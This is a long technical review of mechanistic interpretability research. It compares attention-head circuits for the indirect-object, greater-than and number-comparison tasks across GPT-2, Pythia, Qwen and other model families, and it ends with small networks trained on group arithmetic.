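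Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching. They first identified the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. When they patched the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

They also separated two signals that the S-inhibition heads send. One identifies the repeated name, and the other gives the position where it first appeared. Both affected the name movers, but the position signal had a larger effect.

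The researchers tested whether the name movers copy names by calculating, from each head's weights, what it would write if it attended only to a given name. A head's copy score is the share of cases in which that name is among the five tokens the head promotes most. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

### What the circuit leaves out

The full circuit has 26 attention heads. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads and left the MLPs intact, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This is a good result for faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the circuit is complete.

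Removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated for them. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backups to the circuit. They then removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to check whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and model did so when the removed heads were chosen at random or were all of one type. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit must therefore leave out parts of the model that affect the task.

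Wang and colleagues also did not work out what the MLPs contribute. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them left GPT-2 small unable to do the task.

Average performance is also a poor measure of whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether the circuit gives the same wrong answers as GPT-2 small, and searches for heads to add where it doesn't. The model made only 225 errors on one set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit could reproduce none of them and still look highly faithful.

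### Heads that suppress the right answer

In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting both from zero) and 11.10 make "Mary" less likely. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they stop the model from being too confident.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a more general explanation for head 10.7. For example, when the model reads "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On ordinary web text, this mechanism explains 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

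In the indirect-object task, the name movers promote "Mary", a word that has already appeared, so the head suppresses it. This suppression also explains some of the model's ability to compensate for damage. Removing the name movers leaves less copying, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers are gone.

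There is some evidence of copy suppression in other models. When McDougall and colleagues applied one of their weight-based tests to GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out were among the three that most strongly suppressed the correct name. They also found weaker examples in Pythia. Across models, heads that suppressed names in this task also tended to suppress the expected token in repeated random sequences, a behaviour Olsson and colleagues had seen in some heads of their larger models. Researchers had apparently found the same general behaviour on two narrow tasks and described it differently. However, McDougall and colleagues did not work out the mechanism in the other models.

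### The circuit in GPT-2 Medium

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 Medium, the next size up. A small set of heads directly affected the answer there too, but not all of them attended to the two names, which suggested a more complicated circuit.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, analysed GPT-2 Medium more fully and found every type of head from the original circuit. The main difference was in the negative heads: GPT-2 Medium had one important negative head, which attended only to the second "John". It helped the model by making "John" less likely, and it had a larger direct effect on the answer than any other head.

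### Testing the circuit across Pythia

The main test across model sizes comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training on four tasks:

| Task | Example | Preferred answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" | 70 |
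| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 to 99 over 00 to 32 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" | 200 |

Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model during training, so patching every connection in every copy would have taken too long. Tigges and colleagues instead used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection, or edge, from gradients. They ran each model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with Mary as the giver. The estimate for each edge is roughly:

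effect ≈ (a′ − a) · g

Here a is the value the edge carries on the normal prompt, a′ is the value it carries on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to small changes at the edge's receiving end. The version they used averages g over several points between the two prompts, because a gradient measured at a single point can be misleading.

They then built a circuit from the edges with the largest estimated effects. They searched circuits with up to 5% of the model's edges for the smallest one that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. Every edge outside the circuit was set to its value on the corrupted prompt.

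Tigges and colleagues measured task performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but looked for circuits only in those with up to 2.8 billion, because the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models would have required too much compute. Pythia 70M never learned the indirect-object task, so the detailed comparison of that circuit covers the models with 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

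For those models, they used path patching to ask how much of each step came from the expected types of head:

score = total effect of the expected heads / total effect of all heads on that step

Tigges and colleagues calculated a score for the heads that directly affect the answer, for the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers, and for the induction and duplicate-token heads' influence on the S-inhibition heads. For example, if the effects of all the heads that influence the name movers add up to 2.0, and the S-inhibition heads account for 1.2 of this, the score is 60%.

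The scores were generally above 50% in all four models, and above 70% for the heads that directly affect the answer. Once the circuit had formed, they stayed fairly stable through the rest of training. Because the scores measure the connections between heads, these results are fairly strong evidence of a shared circuit, and they support a specific form of weak universality. A larger Pythia model could have solved the task without S-inhibition heads, in which case its second score would have been low.

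Still, a score slightly above 50% means that heads the researchers could not classify account for almost half of a step. The test for the earliest step was lenient, since a head could qualify with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, but the researchers also checked attention patterns by hand. Because the scores add up the sizes of effects regardless of direction, two models could score equally well even if a type of head helped in one and hurt in the other.

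### What differed between the models

Pythia 160M is a useful comparison with GPT-2 small because both have 12 layers with 12 heads each. The heads with each role at the end of training were:

| Role | GPT-2 small | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the right name | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 |
| Steers attention away from the repeated name | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 |
| Works against the right answer | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.1, 9.5 |
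| Helps by suppressing the wrong name | none reported | 8.9 |

Heads with the same index do not necessarily have the same role in the two models. Head 10.7 suppresses the correct name in GPT-2 small but copies it in Pythia 160M. In both models, though, the S-inhibition heads are in earlier layers than most of the name movers.

Pythia 160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although the larger Pythia models do. It seems to detect the repeated name using induction heads alone. In GPT-2 small, both types of head provide this information, so a model could lack one type and still use the same overall method.

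Copy suppression works against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but Tigges and colleagues found that it helps overall in Pythia. Both names are already likely when the information reaches these heads, and the heads suppress "John", the one that has appeared more often. The same basic operation can therefore help or hurt, depending on what earlier layers have predicted. The effect also varies within each family. Tigges and colleagues labelled one copy-suppression head in Pythia 160M as helpful and another as harmful, and the negative head in GPT-2 Medium also helped.

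Individual heads also changed function during training. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. By the end of training, it was one of the circuit's induction heads. The model's performance did not fall when heads like this changed, because other heads took over their functions. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms that compensate for ablated heads may be involved, but they did not test this.

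If the name movers in one model can change while the method stays the same, then finding different heads in two models is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. Circuit components were generally more stable in the larger models, although the gendered-pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training.

Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in the circuit was 0.72 for the indirect-object and subject-verb tasks, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With only five model sizes, the lower figures could easily be due to chance. Tigges and colleagues think that larger models spread each role over more heads instead of making individual heads more specialised. If so, a researcher who knows the circuit in Pythia 160M would know which types of head to look for in Pythia 2.8B, but not how many to expect.

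### Learning the tasks at the same time

Pythia models of different sizes also learned the tasks after similar amounts of training. Name movers formed after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the models became able to identify the indirect object or just before. All the models except the smallest reached about the same final performance.

Larger models did not always learn the indirect-object task faster. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned it at about the same rate as Pythia 160M. Tigges and colleagues think the time the heads take to form may limit how quickly any model can learn the task.

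They also note that the shared training data could explain the similar timing. As with induction heads, the timing therefore adds little to the evidence from the circuits.

### Successor heads and the greater-than task

The greater-than circuit uses induction heads and successor heads. A successor head raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "12" after "11". These heads also tend to favour larger numbers over smaller ones, which would help a model choose a later year.

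Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, identified these heads from the models' weights. They calculated how a head would change the logits if it attended only to one word:

change in logits = W_U · W_O W_V · MLP₀(embedding of "Monday")

MLP₀ is the model's first MLP, W_O and W_V belong to the head, and W_U converts the result into logits. The head passes the test for "Monday" if it raises the logit for "Tuesday" more than that for any other day. Gould and colleagues ran this test on numbers, days, months and letters, and called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of the words.

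Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models. Their test uses the weights, which avoids some of the problems with attention patterns. The heads are not universal, since GPT-2 Large has none that pass the test. GPT-2 Small and the larger GPT-2 XL both have heads that pass, so GPT-2 Large is not simply too small to have one. They describe their results as evidence for weak universality.

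To study how the models represent the items, they also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a small number of features. They found features in Pythia 1.4B that correspond to a number's last digit. The feature for 2, for instance, is active for "2", "32", "second" and "February". When they removed the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the successor head produced "eighth" instead of "sixth".

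The same last-digit pattern appeared in Pythia 2.8B and a retrained version of GPT-2 Medium, so these models seem to share part of a representation as well as a type of head. But the features did not explain how the heads handle days or letters. In ordinary text, the successor head in Pythia 1.4B helped complete acronyms as well as sequences.

In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that the greater-than ability appeared just after induction heads formed, at about 2 billion tokens, and that successor heads formed at around the same time. All models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task at roughly the same rate. In most of them, successor behaviour later weakened but performance on the task did not. Perhaps fewer heads showed this behaviour, but each had more effect.

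Tigges and colleagues confirmed that the greater-than circuits contained the expected types of head, but they calculated the step-by-step scores only for the indirect-object circuit. The greater-than results are therefore weaker evidence that models of different sizes use the same algorithm.

### Using the same heads for another task

If a model has a separate circuit for every task, we learn little about the other things larger models do by finding that one circuit recurs in them. Merullo and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 Medium reuses the indirect-object circuit for a task about colored objects. A prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's color. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several earlier words and copy it.

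Merullo and colleagues selected the most important 2% of heads for each task. The two groups contained 32 distinct heads, of which 25 (78%) were in both. Duplicate-token and induction heads detected that "pencil" had appeared before, and many of the heads that copied names also copied the color.

In the middle step, three "content gatherer" heads directed the name movers' attention toward certain tokens, whereas the S-inhibition heads in the other task directed it away from certain tokens. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

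Li and Subramani found that circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap too, so the 78% figure is not conclusive by itself. But Merullo and colleagues note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares almost nothing with the indirect-object circuit, so this much overlap is not inevitable.

Merullo and colleagues found better evidence by intervening on the model. On the color task, the S-inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colors, including the right one. The researchers adjusted four heads to make this part of the model behave as it does in the indirect-object task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the original circuit. This shows that the connection between these heads works for colors as well as names, but not that the model could have produced the correct signal itself, since the researchers supplied it.

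### One model family and four simple tasks

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn. This makes it possible to compare models of different sizes, but it also means the larger models were tested only on things a small model can do. Harder tasks may have more possible solutions, and Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that circuits for those tasks would vary more with size.

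All the models in their study also came from one family, Pythia. The findings in GPT-2 Medium add evidence from only one larger model in one other family. Other families may distribute the computation differently across heads. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) found that ablating a single head removed at least 80% of the preference for the right name in Qwen2.5 models, while the same effect in Pythia required ablating two to five heads.

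## The same task in different model families

Model families differ in almost every respect, so a difference in circuits is harder to explain between families than within one. Two studies from 2026 varied both family and size. One used number comparison, and the other used three tasks, including the indirect-object task.

### How GPT-2 small compares years

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the greater-than task, in which "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small assigned valid years an average of 81.7 percentage points more total probability than invalid ones.

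The researchers used path patching with a second set of prompts in which the start year ended in "01". Given this input, a component that normally promotes years after 1732 will promote years after 1701, many of which are wrong for the original prompt.

The circuit consists of seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. At the end of the sentence, the heads attend to "32" and write it into the residual stream. By themselves they would make "32" the most likely answer. The MLPs do the comparison. Those in layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of all later years, and the one in layer 11 does so for roughly the next 50 years. The layer-8 MLP affects the output mostly through the other three. In the layer-10 MLP, the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons together produce a rough version of the comparison, though no single neuron performs it.

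The model kept 89.5% of its performance when every path outside the circuit received the "01" input. When the circuit received that input instead, the model favoured invalid years by 36.6 points.

The circuit is not a general procedure for comparing numbers. GPT-2 small also uses it, appropriately, for price ranges. But the model uses the same circuit for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" and wrongly predicts a later year. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", the model repeats "32".

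### A yes-or-no version in Qwen2.5-3B

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the logits for "Yes" and "No". The models had between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, and each answered at least 98% of 1,000 prompts correctly.

The study used this format to find a circuit for making a judgment, whereas GPT-2 small had to produce a later year. The study therefore tests whether the six newer models share a circuit with one another, not whether GPT-2's circuit recurs in them.

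The researchers began with Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. They made pairs of prompts by swapping the two numbers, so that the right answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They then copied activations from the "Yes" run into the "No" run and calculated:

score = (z_patched − z_no) / (z_yes − z_no)

Here z measures how strongly the model favours "Yes" in each run. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the "Yes" answer.

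Patching the first digit of either number had a measurable effect, as expected, because the first digit usually decides the comparison. At the end of the prompt, the important change was in layer 24. Head 24.5 scored 0.37 and head 24.7 scored 0.20, while no other head scored above 0.08. The same two heads ranked highest for two-digit and eight-digit numbers.

Bhardia and colleagues analyzed the outputs of these heads with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. "Yes" prompts and "No" prompts formed separate groups along the main direction of each head's output. The two groups were not separated in the residual stream entering layer 24, but they were in the stream entering layer 25. The researchers concluded that the two heads create the signal rather than amplify an existing one.

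To test whether the signal affects the answer, they also added different amounts of each head's main direction to its output, a technique called steering. The gap between the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No" changed roughly in proportion to the amount added, and the answer often flipped.

Steering is good evidence that the heads influence the answer, but the evidence that they create the signal is weaker. A plot of the two main directions can miss information in other directions. The model could also finish the comparison at an earlier token and use the two heads to move the result to the end of the prompt. Path patching showed that both heads depend on head 20.12, so at least some of the computation happens earlier. The study did not trace the step that compares the digits.

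### Where the other models differ

Bhardia and colleagues repeated the analysis on the other five models. The table gives the heads with the highest patching scores and the point at which "Yes" and "No" prompts separate in the residual stream:

| Model | Layers | Strongest heads | Next head's score | Separation visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 (0.32), 17.11 (0.28) | 0.17 | after layer 17 |
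| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 (0.37), 24.7 (0.20) | 0.07 | after layer 24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 (0.33) | 0.17 | after layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 (0.22; the paper's text has 18.5) | 0.13 | after layer 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15.4 (0.23) | 0.09 | before layer 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 25.8 (0.08) | 0.07 | partly before layer 18 |

In every Qwen model, across two generations and a fourfold range of sizes, one or two heads write the answer between 60% and 67% of the way through the network.

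The earlier steps are less similar across models. In Qwen3-1.7B, as in Qwen2.5-3B, a single earlier head feeds both of the heads that write the answer. But the strongest link that path patching found between heads was only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B. The Qwen models therefore seem to share the last step of the circuit, but there is much less evidence that they share the whole circuit.

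In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the signal appears about 40% of the way through, before the strongest head. That head probably passes on or amplifies an answer the model has already computed. Bhardia and colleagues also concluded that these two models spread the computation over many heads. Their scores support this for Gemma 2, where the strongest head barely stands out, but less so for Llama 3, where the strongest head scores 2.6 times as high as the next one. In Qwen2.5-7B the ratio is only 1.7.

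The researchers did no path patching in Llama 3 or Gemma 2, because they had no clearly defined set of heads to trace back from. They acknowledge that both models could have a circuit that their methods are poorly suited to finding.

Training and tokenization could also explain some of the differences. The Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models were instruction-tuned, while the study doesn't label the Qwen models that way. Llama 3 also seems to split a four-digit number into two tokens, the first with three digits, whereas the others use one token per digit. A model might well finish comparing "192" with "198" sooner if it does so in one step rather than digit by digit.

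In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter transformers to add and found separate evidence that tokenization affects how models represent numbers. When the numbers spanned several tokens, a simple classifier could almost always read a number's last digit from its embedding. When every number fitted into one token, the representations the models learned depended on the optimizer and the random seed. However, Gemma 2 seems to split numbers the same way as the Qwen models, so tokenization can't explain how Gemma differs from them.

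### Holding the tokens fixed

Xu avoided this problem in a comparison of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE by using only words that were single tokens in all three models. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time.

On the indirect-object task, Xu looked for heads with the attention patterns expected from the GPT-2 circuit and removed one type at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

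| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Five name-mover candidates | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five S-inhibition candidates | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The models had heads of the expected types but depended on them to very different degrees. OLMo 1B and OLMoE have similar designs and training data, yet removing the candidate S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy only in OLMo. The effect of removing five heads selected for the greater-than task also varied, with accuracy on that task falling by 69 points in Pythia 1B, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo.

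Measuring only accuracy exaggerates some of these differences. In OLMoE, removing the candidate S-inhibition heads left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the right name's logit advantage over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads still contributed to choosing between the names, but the model rarely needed them to rank the right name first.

### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh proposed a more specific explanation, that differences between families come from the type of attention they use. In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. A model generating text uses a lot of memory to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head.

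With h query heads and n key-value heads in a layer, each key-value head serves r = h/n query heads. Numbering both from zero, the attention result for query head i is:

Attnᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ Kₘᵀ / √d) Vₘ, where m = ⌊i / r⌋

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the size of a head. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads in each layer. Query heads 0 to 5 share one key-value head and heads 6 to 11 share the other. The heads in a group can still attend to different tokens, because their queries differ.

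Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were identifying the indirect object, continuing a repeated pair of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The number of ablations needed was:

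| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts the model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts known across the family | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the text of the paper gives eight ablations instead of one.)

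Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts a circuit's concentration better than size does. Many recent large models share keys and values in some way, so their circuits might be easier to study than researchers expect.

### What a single ablation removes

The counts for the two families measure different things. In Qwen2.5, one ablation appears to remove a key-value head and all six or seven query heads that depend on it. On the indirect-object task, the five most important heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B were heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all belong to one group. In each of the other two Qwen models, the top five also came from a single group.

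One ablation in Qwen2.5 therefore disables more query heads than the two to five that had to be disabled in Pythia, so the indirect-object results give no reason to think that Qwen's circuit is concentrated in fewer query heads than Pythia's.

The induction results are ambiguous for the same reason. The six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B disabled 36 of its 336 query heads (11%) if they all hit different groups, and fewer if some hit the same group. Pythia 1.4B lost 22 of 384 (6%). Factual recall is the only task where the gap is too large to be explained by how heads are counted, except in Pythia 6.9B on the facts it knew, where four heads were enough.

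Grouped heads can also make a circuit look weaker than it is. In Mistral-7B, four query heads share each key-value head. *A Implies B* (2024) notes that patching one query head may have little effect, because others in its group may do a similar job and outweigh it. The paper therefore patches whole groups as well as single heads.

The indirect-object test was also rather easy to disrupt. The intact Pythia models gave the right name a lead of only 0.29 to 0.55 logits, compared with 4.00 for Pythia 1B on Xu's prompts. For Pythia 160M, an 80% loss was a change of just 0.23 logits. Venkatesh also ranked the heads using only 20 sentences, although the ablations used 500.

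### Is the layer-0 bottleneck a circuit?

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most important group for the indirect-object task was in layer 0, and the same group was also the most important for factual recall. The two tasks have little in common, so this group may do early processing that most later computation needs. If so, removing it would damage almost any task.

As a control, Venkatesh removed a randomly chosen head from the middle layers, which did not hurt performance on the indirect-object task. Removing heads from other layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved its accuracy on factual recall. These controls show that layer 0 is unusually important, but not that the group belongs to a circuit for either task. To test that, one would remove the other groups in layer 0 and measure how well the damaged model predicts unrelated text.

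Xu ran a similar check in a 51-million-parameter model that had learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. Retrieval depended mostly on four of the 16 heads in layer 0. Removing those four cut retrieval accuracy from 84% to 15% but raised the loss on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82 nats. Removing all 16 raised the loss to 3.96 nats, so the model typically gave the correct token about a tenth of the probability that the intact model did. Retrieval accuracy fell to 13%, barely lower than with four heads removed, so an experiment that measured only retrieval would have missed the general damage.

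Size also mattered within Qwen2.5. Removing all the attention heads in layer 0 reduced factual accuracy by 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model, but by only 36% in the 0.5B model, whose most important head for this task was in layer 4. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Three models are weak evidence for a sharp transition, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that architecture matters rather than scale.

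The factual-recall results for Pythia have a different problem. Venkatesh had to remove 135 of Pythia 160M's 144 attention heads, which is hardly a circuit in the usual sense. Earlier work has also located much of factual recall in the MLPs, which Venkatesh did not ablate.

Venkatesh also gave the two families different factual prompts. Pythia models completed plain sentences, while Qwen models got prompts in a question-and-answer format. The comparison used only facts that every model in a family got right, which left 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen. Some of the difference between the families' results could come from the prompt format or from the facts.

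### The missing induction circuit in Pythia 160M

Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia 160M. The test used a sequence of random tokens in which A is followed by B and A appears again at the end. On average, the model's loss on B was 7.7 nats higher than random guessing would give, so it typically gave B about 2,100 times less probability than a random guess would. Removing up to 20 heads made no meaningful difference.

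Other researchers have found induction heads, which form part of the indirect-object circuit, in this model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also measured induction scores in Pythia 160M and reports that some heads grew stronger as others weakened. Venkatesh measured a head in layer 8 that puts about 67% of its attention on the position induction would select.

Xu used sequences of almost the same form and found that Pythia 160M ranked B first 4.7% of the time, which is low but far above chance. Removing two heads, 8.2 and 5.0, reduced this to 0.05%. Xu's result is compatible with Venkatesh's, because a model can rank B first on a few prompts and still have a very high average loss if it gives B almost no probability on most of the others. Pythia 160M seems to have induction heads but to do badly on this kind of test. It already did worse than guessing on Venkatesh's measure, so the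 ablations had no above-chance performance to remove.

Xu's results also cast doubt on the claim that multi-head attention spreads induction over dozens of heads. Removing 11 of Pythia 410M's 384 heads reduced accuracy from 3.7% to zero, and removing three of Pythia 1B's 128 heads reduced it from 4.05% to 0.25%. These results don't directly contradict Venkatesh's 22 and 28, because the model sizes and measures differ and the random controls in Pythia 1B were unstable. But they show that a multi-head model can depend on a small number of induction heads.

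### Family or attention type?

Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizers and training recipes as well as attention type. Venkatesh acknowledges this, but considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation for the results.

The number-comparison study is a reason to doubt that sharing keys and values is enough to concentrate a circuit in one or two heads. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also use grouped-query attention, so we would expect both to resemble Qwen, and Gemma 2 clearly doesn't. This isn't conclusive because the tasks are different, but it suggests that something else about the Qwen models matters.

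Some evidence suggests that the placement of induction heads varies with architecture. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter, 24-layer model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shared vector. They found all five of the model's induction heads in layer 12. They suggest that the shared vector makes it efficient for induction heads to form together. But they trained only one model and compared it with Anthropic's 2022 results instead of a multi-head model of their own, so the clustering could have other causes.

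### What a matched experiment would need

To isolate the effect of attention type, researchers would have to train models that differ in little else. Fu and colleagues ran this kind of controlled comparison for number embeddings, training 300-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens and changing one factor at a time. They scored how well a classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding, with 0 for chance and 100 for perfect. Switching a transformer's optimizer from AdamW to Muon raised the score from 72 to 85, while an LSTM, an older type of network, stayed near chance on the same data. If the optimizer alone can change what a model learns this much, the many differences between Pythia and Qwen2.5 may also matter.

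A matched test of grouped-query attention would change only the number of key-value heads, keeping the same data, data order, tokenizer, optimizer, number of layers and number of query heads. Grouped-query models have fewer parameters in their attention layers, so researchers would have to decide whether to enlarge the MLPs to compensate. They would also need to train models of several sizes to compare the effect of attention type with that of scale, and use several seeds to see how much circuits vary by chance.

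The ablations would have to match too. Researchers could remove the outputs of individual query heads in both kinds of model, using identical prompts, and check after each removal whether the model could still predict unrelated text.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment for circuits, but others have trained suitable models for other purposes. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) describes 500-million-parameter models with each type of attention, trained on the same 15 billion tokens. The two types gave consistent results on language benchmarks, but those results don't show whether their circuits were alike.

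*Memory Attention* (2026) describes another useful pair of 24-layer models. Both have 16 query heads of the same size in each layer, but one has 16 key-value heads and the other has 8. A third model has a single key-value head, but it also has fewer, larger query heads, so a difference in its circuits would be harder to interpret.

Converting an existing model would take less compute. *GQA* (2023) describes a method that averages the key and value matrices of several heads, then continues training for a small fraction of the original steps. Researchers could convert Pythia 1.4B and see whether its induction circuit became more concentrated. They would have to give an unconverted copy the same extra training, since that training alone could change the circuit.

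## Small networks trained on group arithmetic

It is hard to say how similarly two language models pick out an indirect object, because nobody knows exactly what algorithm they should use. Arithmetic on a small, fixed set of numbers is easier to study because researchers can train a network on nothing else, test it on every possible input and write the candidate algorithms as formulas. Researchers have still disagreed about which algorithms these networks use.

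### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because the count starts again after 12. In general, (a + b) mod n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n.

A network can do this by adding angles. Each hour on a clock is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which points in the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. A group led by Neel Nanda found that a small transformer trained on addition mod 113 had learned a version of this method. Its embeddings contained the cosine and sine of each number's angle, and its score for a candidate answer c was roughly:

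logit(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n), summing over a few values of k

Each cosine is largest when c is the right answer. The number k, called a frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, k = 1 puts them 30° apart and k = 5 puts them 150° apart.

The network needs several frequencies because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a single circle also gives high scores to numbers near the right answer. With k = 1 on a 12-hour clock, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. If we add a second circle with k = 5, the right answer scores 2 and no other number scores more than 1.

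### Groups and representations

A group is a set of operations that we can combine. Doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, one of the operations changes nothing, and every operation can be undone by an operation in the set. The 12 ways of turning a clock hand by a whole number of hours form a group. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another, called S5, in which doing two shuffles in the opposite order can give a different result.

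A representation assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For example, the "sign" representation assigns 1 to every shuffle that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to every shuffle that takes an odd number. Two odd shuffles in a row make an even one, which matches −1 × −1 = 1. These are 1 × 1 matrices, and all even shuffles share the same one. The "standard" representation of S5 uses 4 × 4 matrices and assigns a different one to every shuffle.

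Every representation of a finite group is a combination of basic ones, called irreducible representations. S5 has six, besides the trivial one that assigns 1 to every element. For modular addition, the useful ones are rotations, one for each frequency.

### A shared family of solutions

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use representations to combine the elements of any finite group. Given two elements a and b, the network would:

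1. convert them into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its embeddings;
2. multiply the matrices in its hidden layer, which gives ρ(ab);
3. score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

If c is the right answer, the last product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), so the method Nanda's group found is a special case.

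The researchers first examined a network trained on S5, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention. The network used seven neurons for the sign representation and 119 for the standard one, and the other two were never active. The two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest seemed to be noise.

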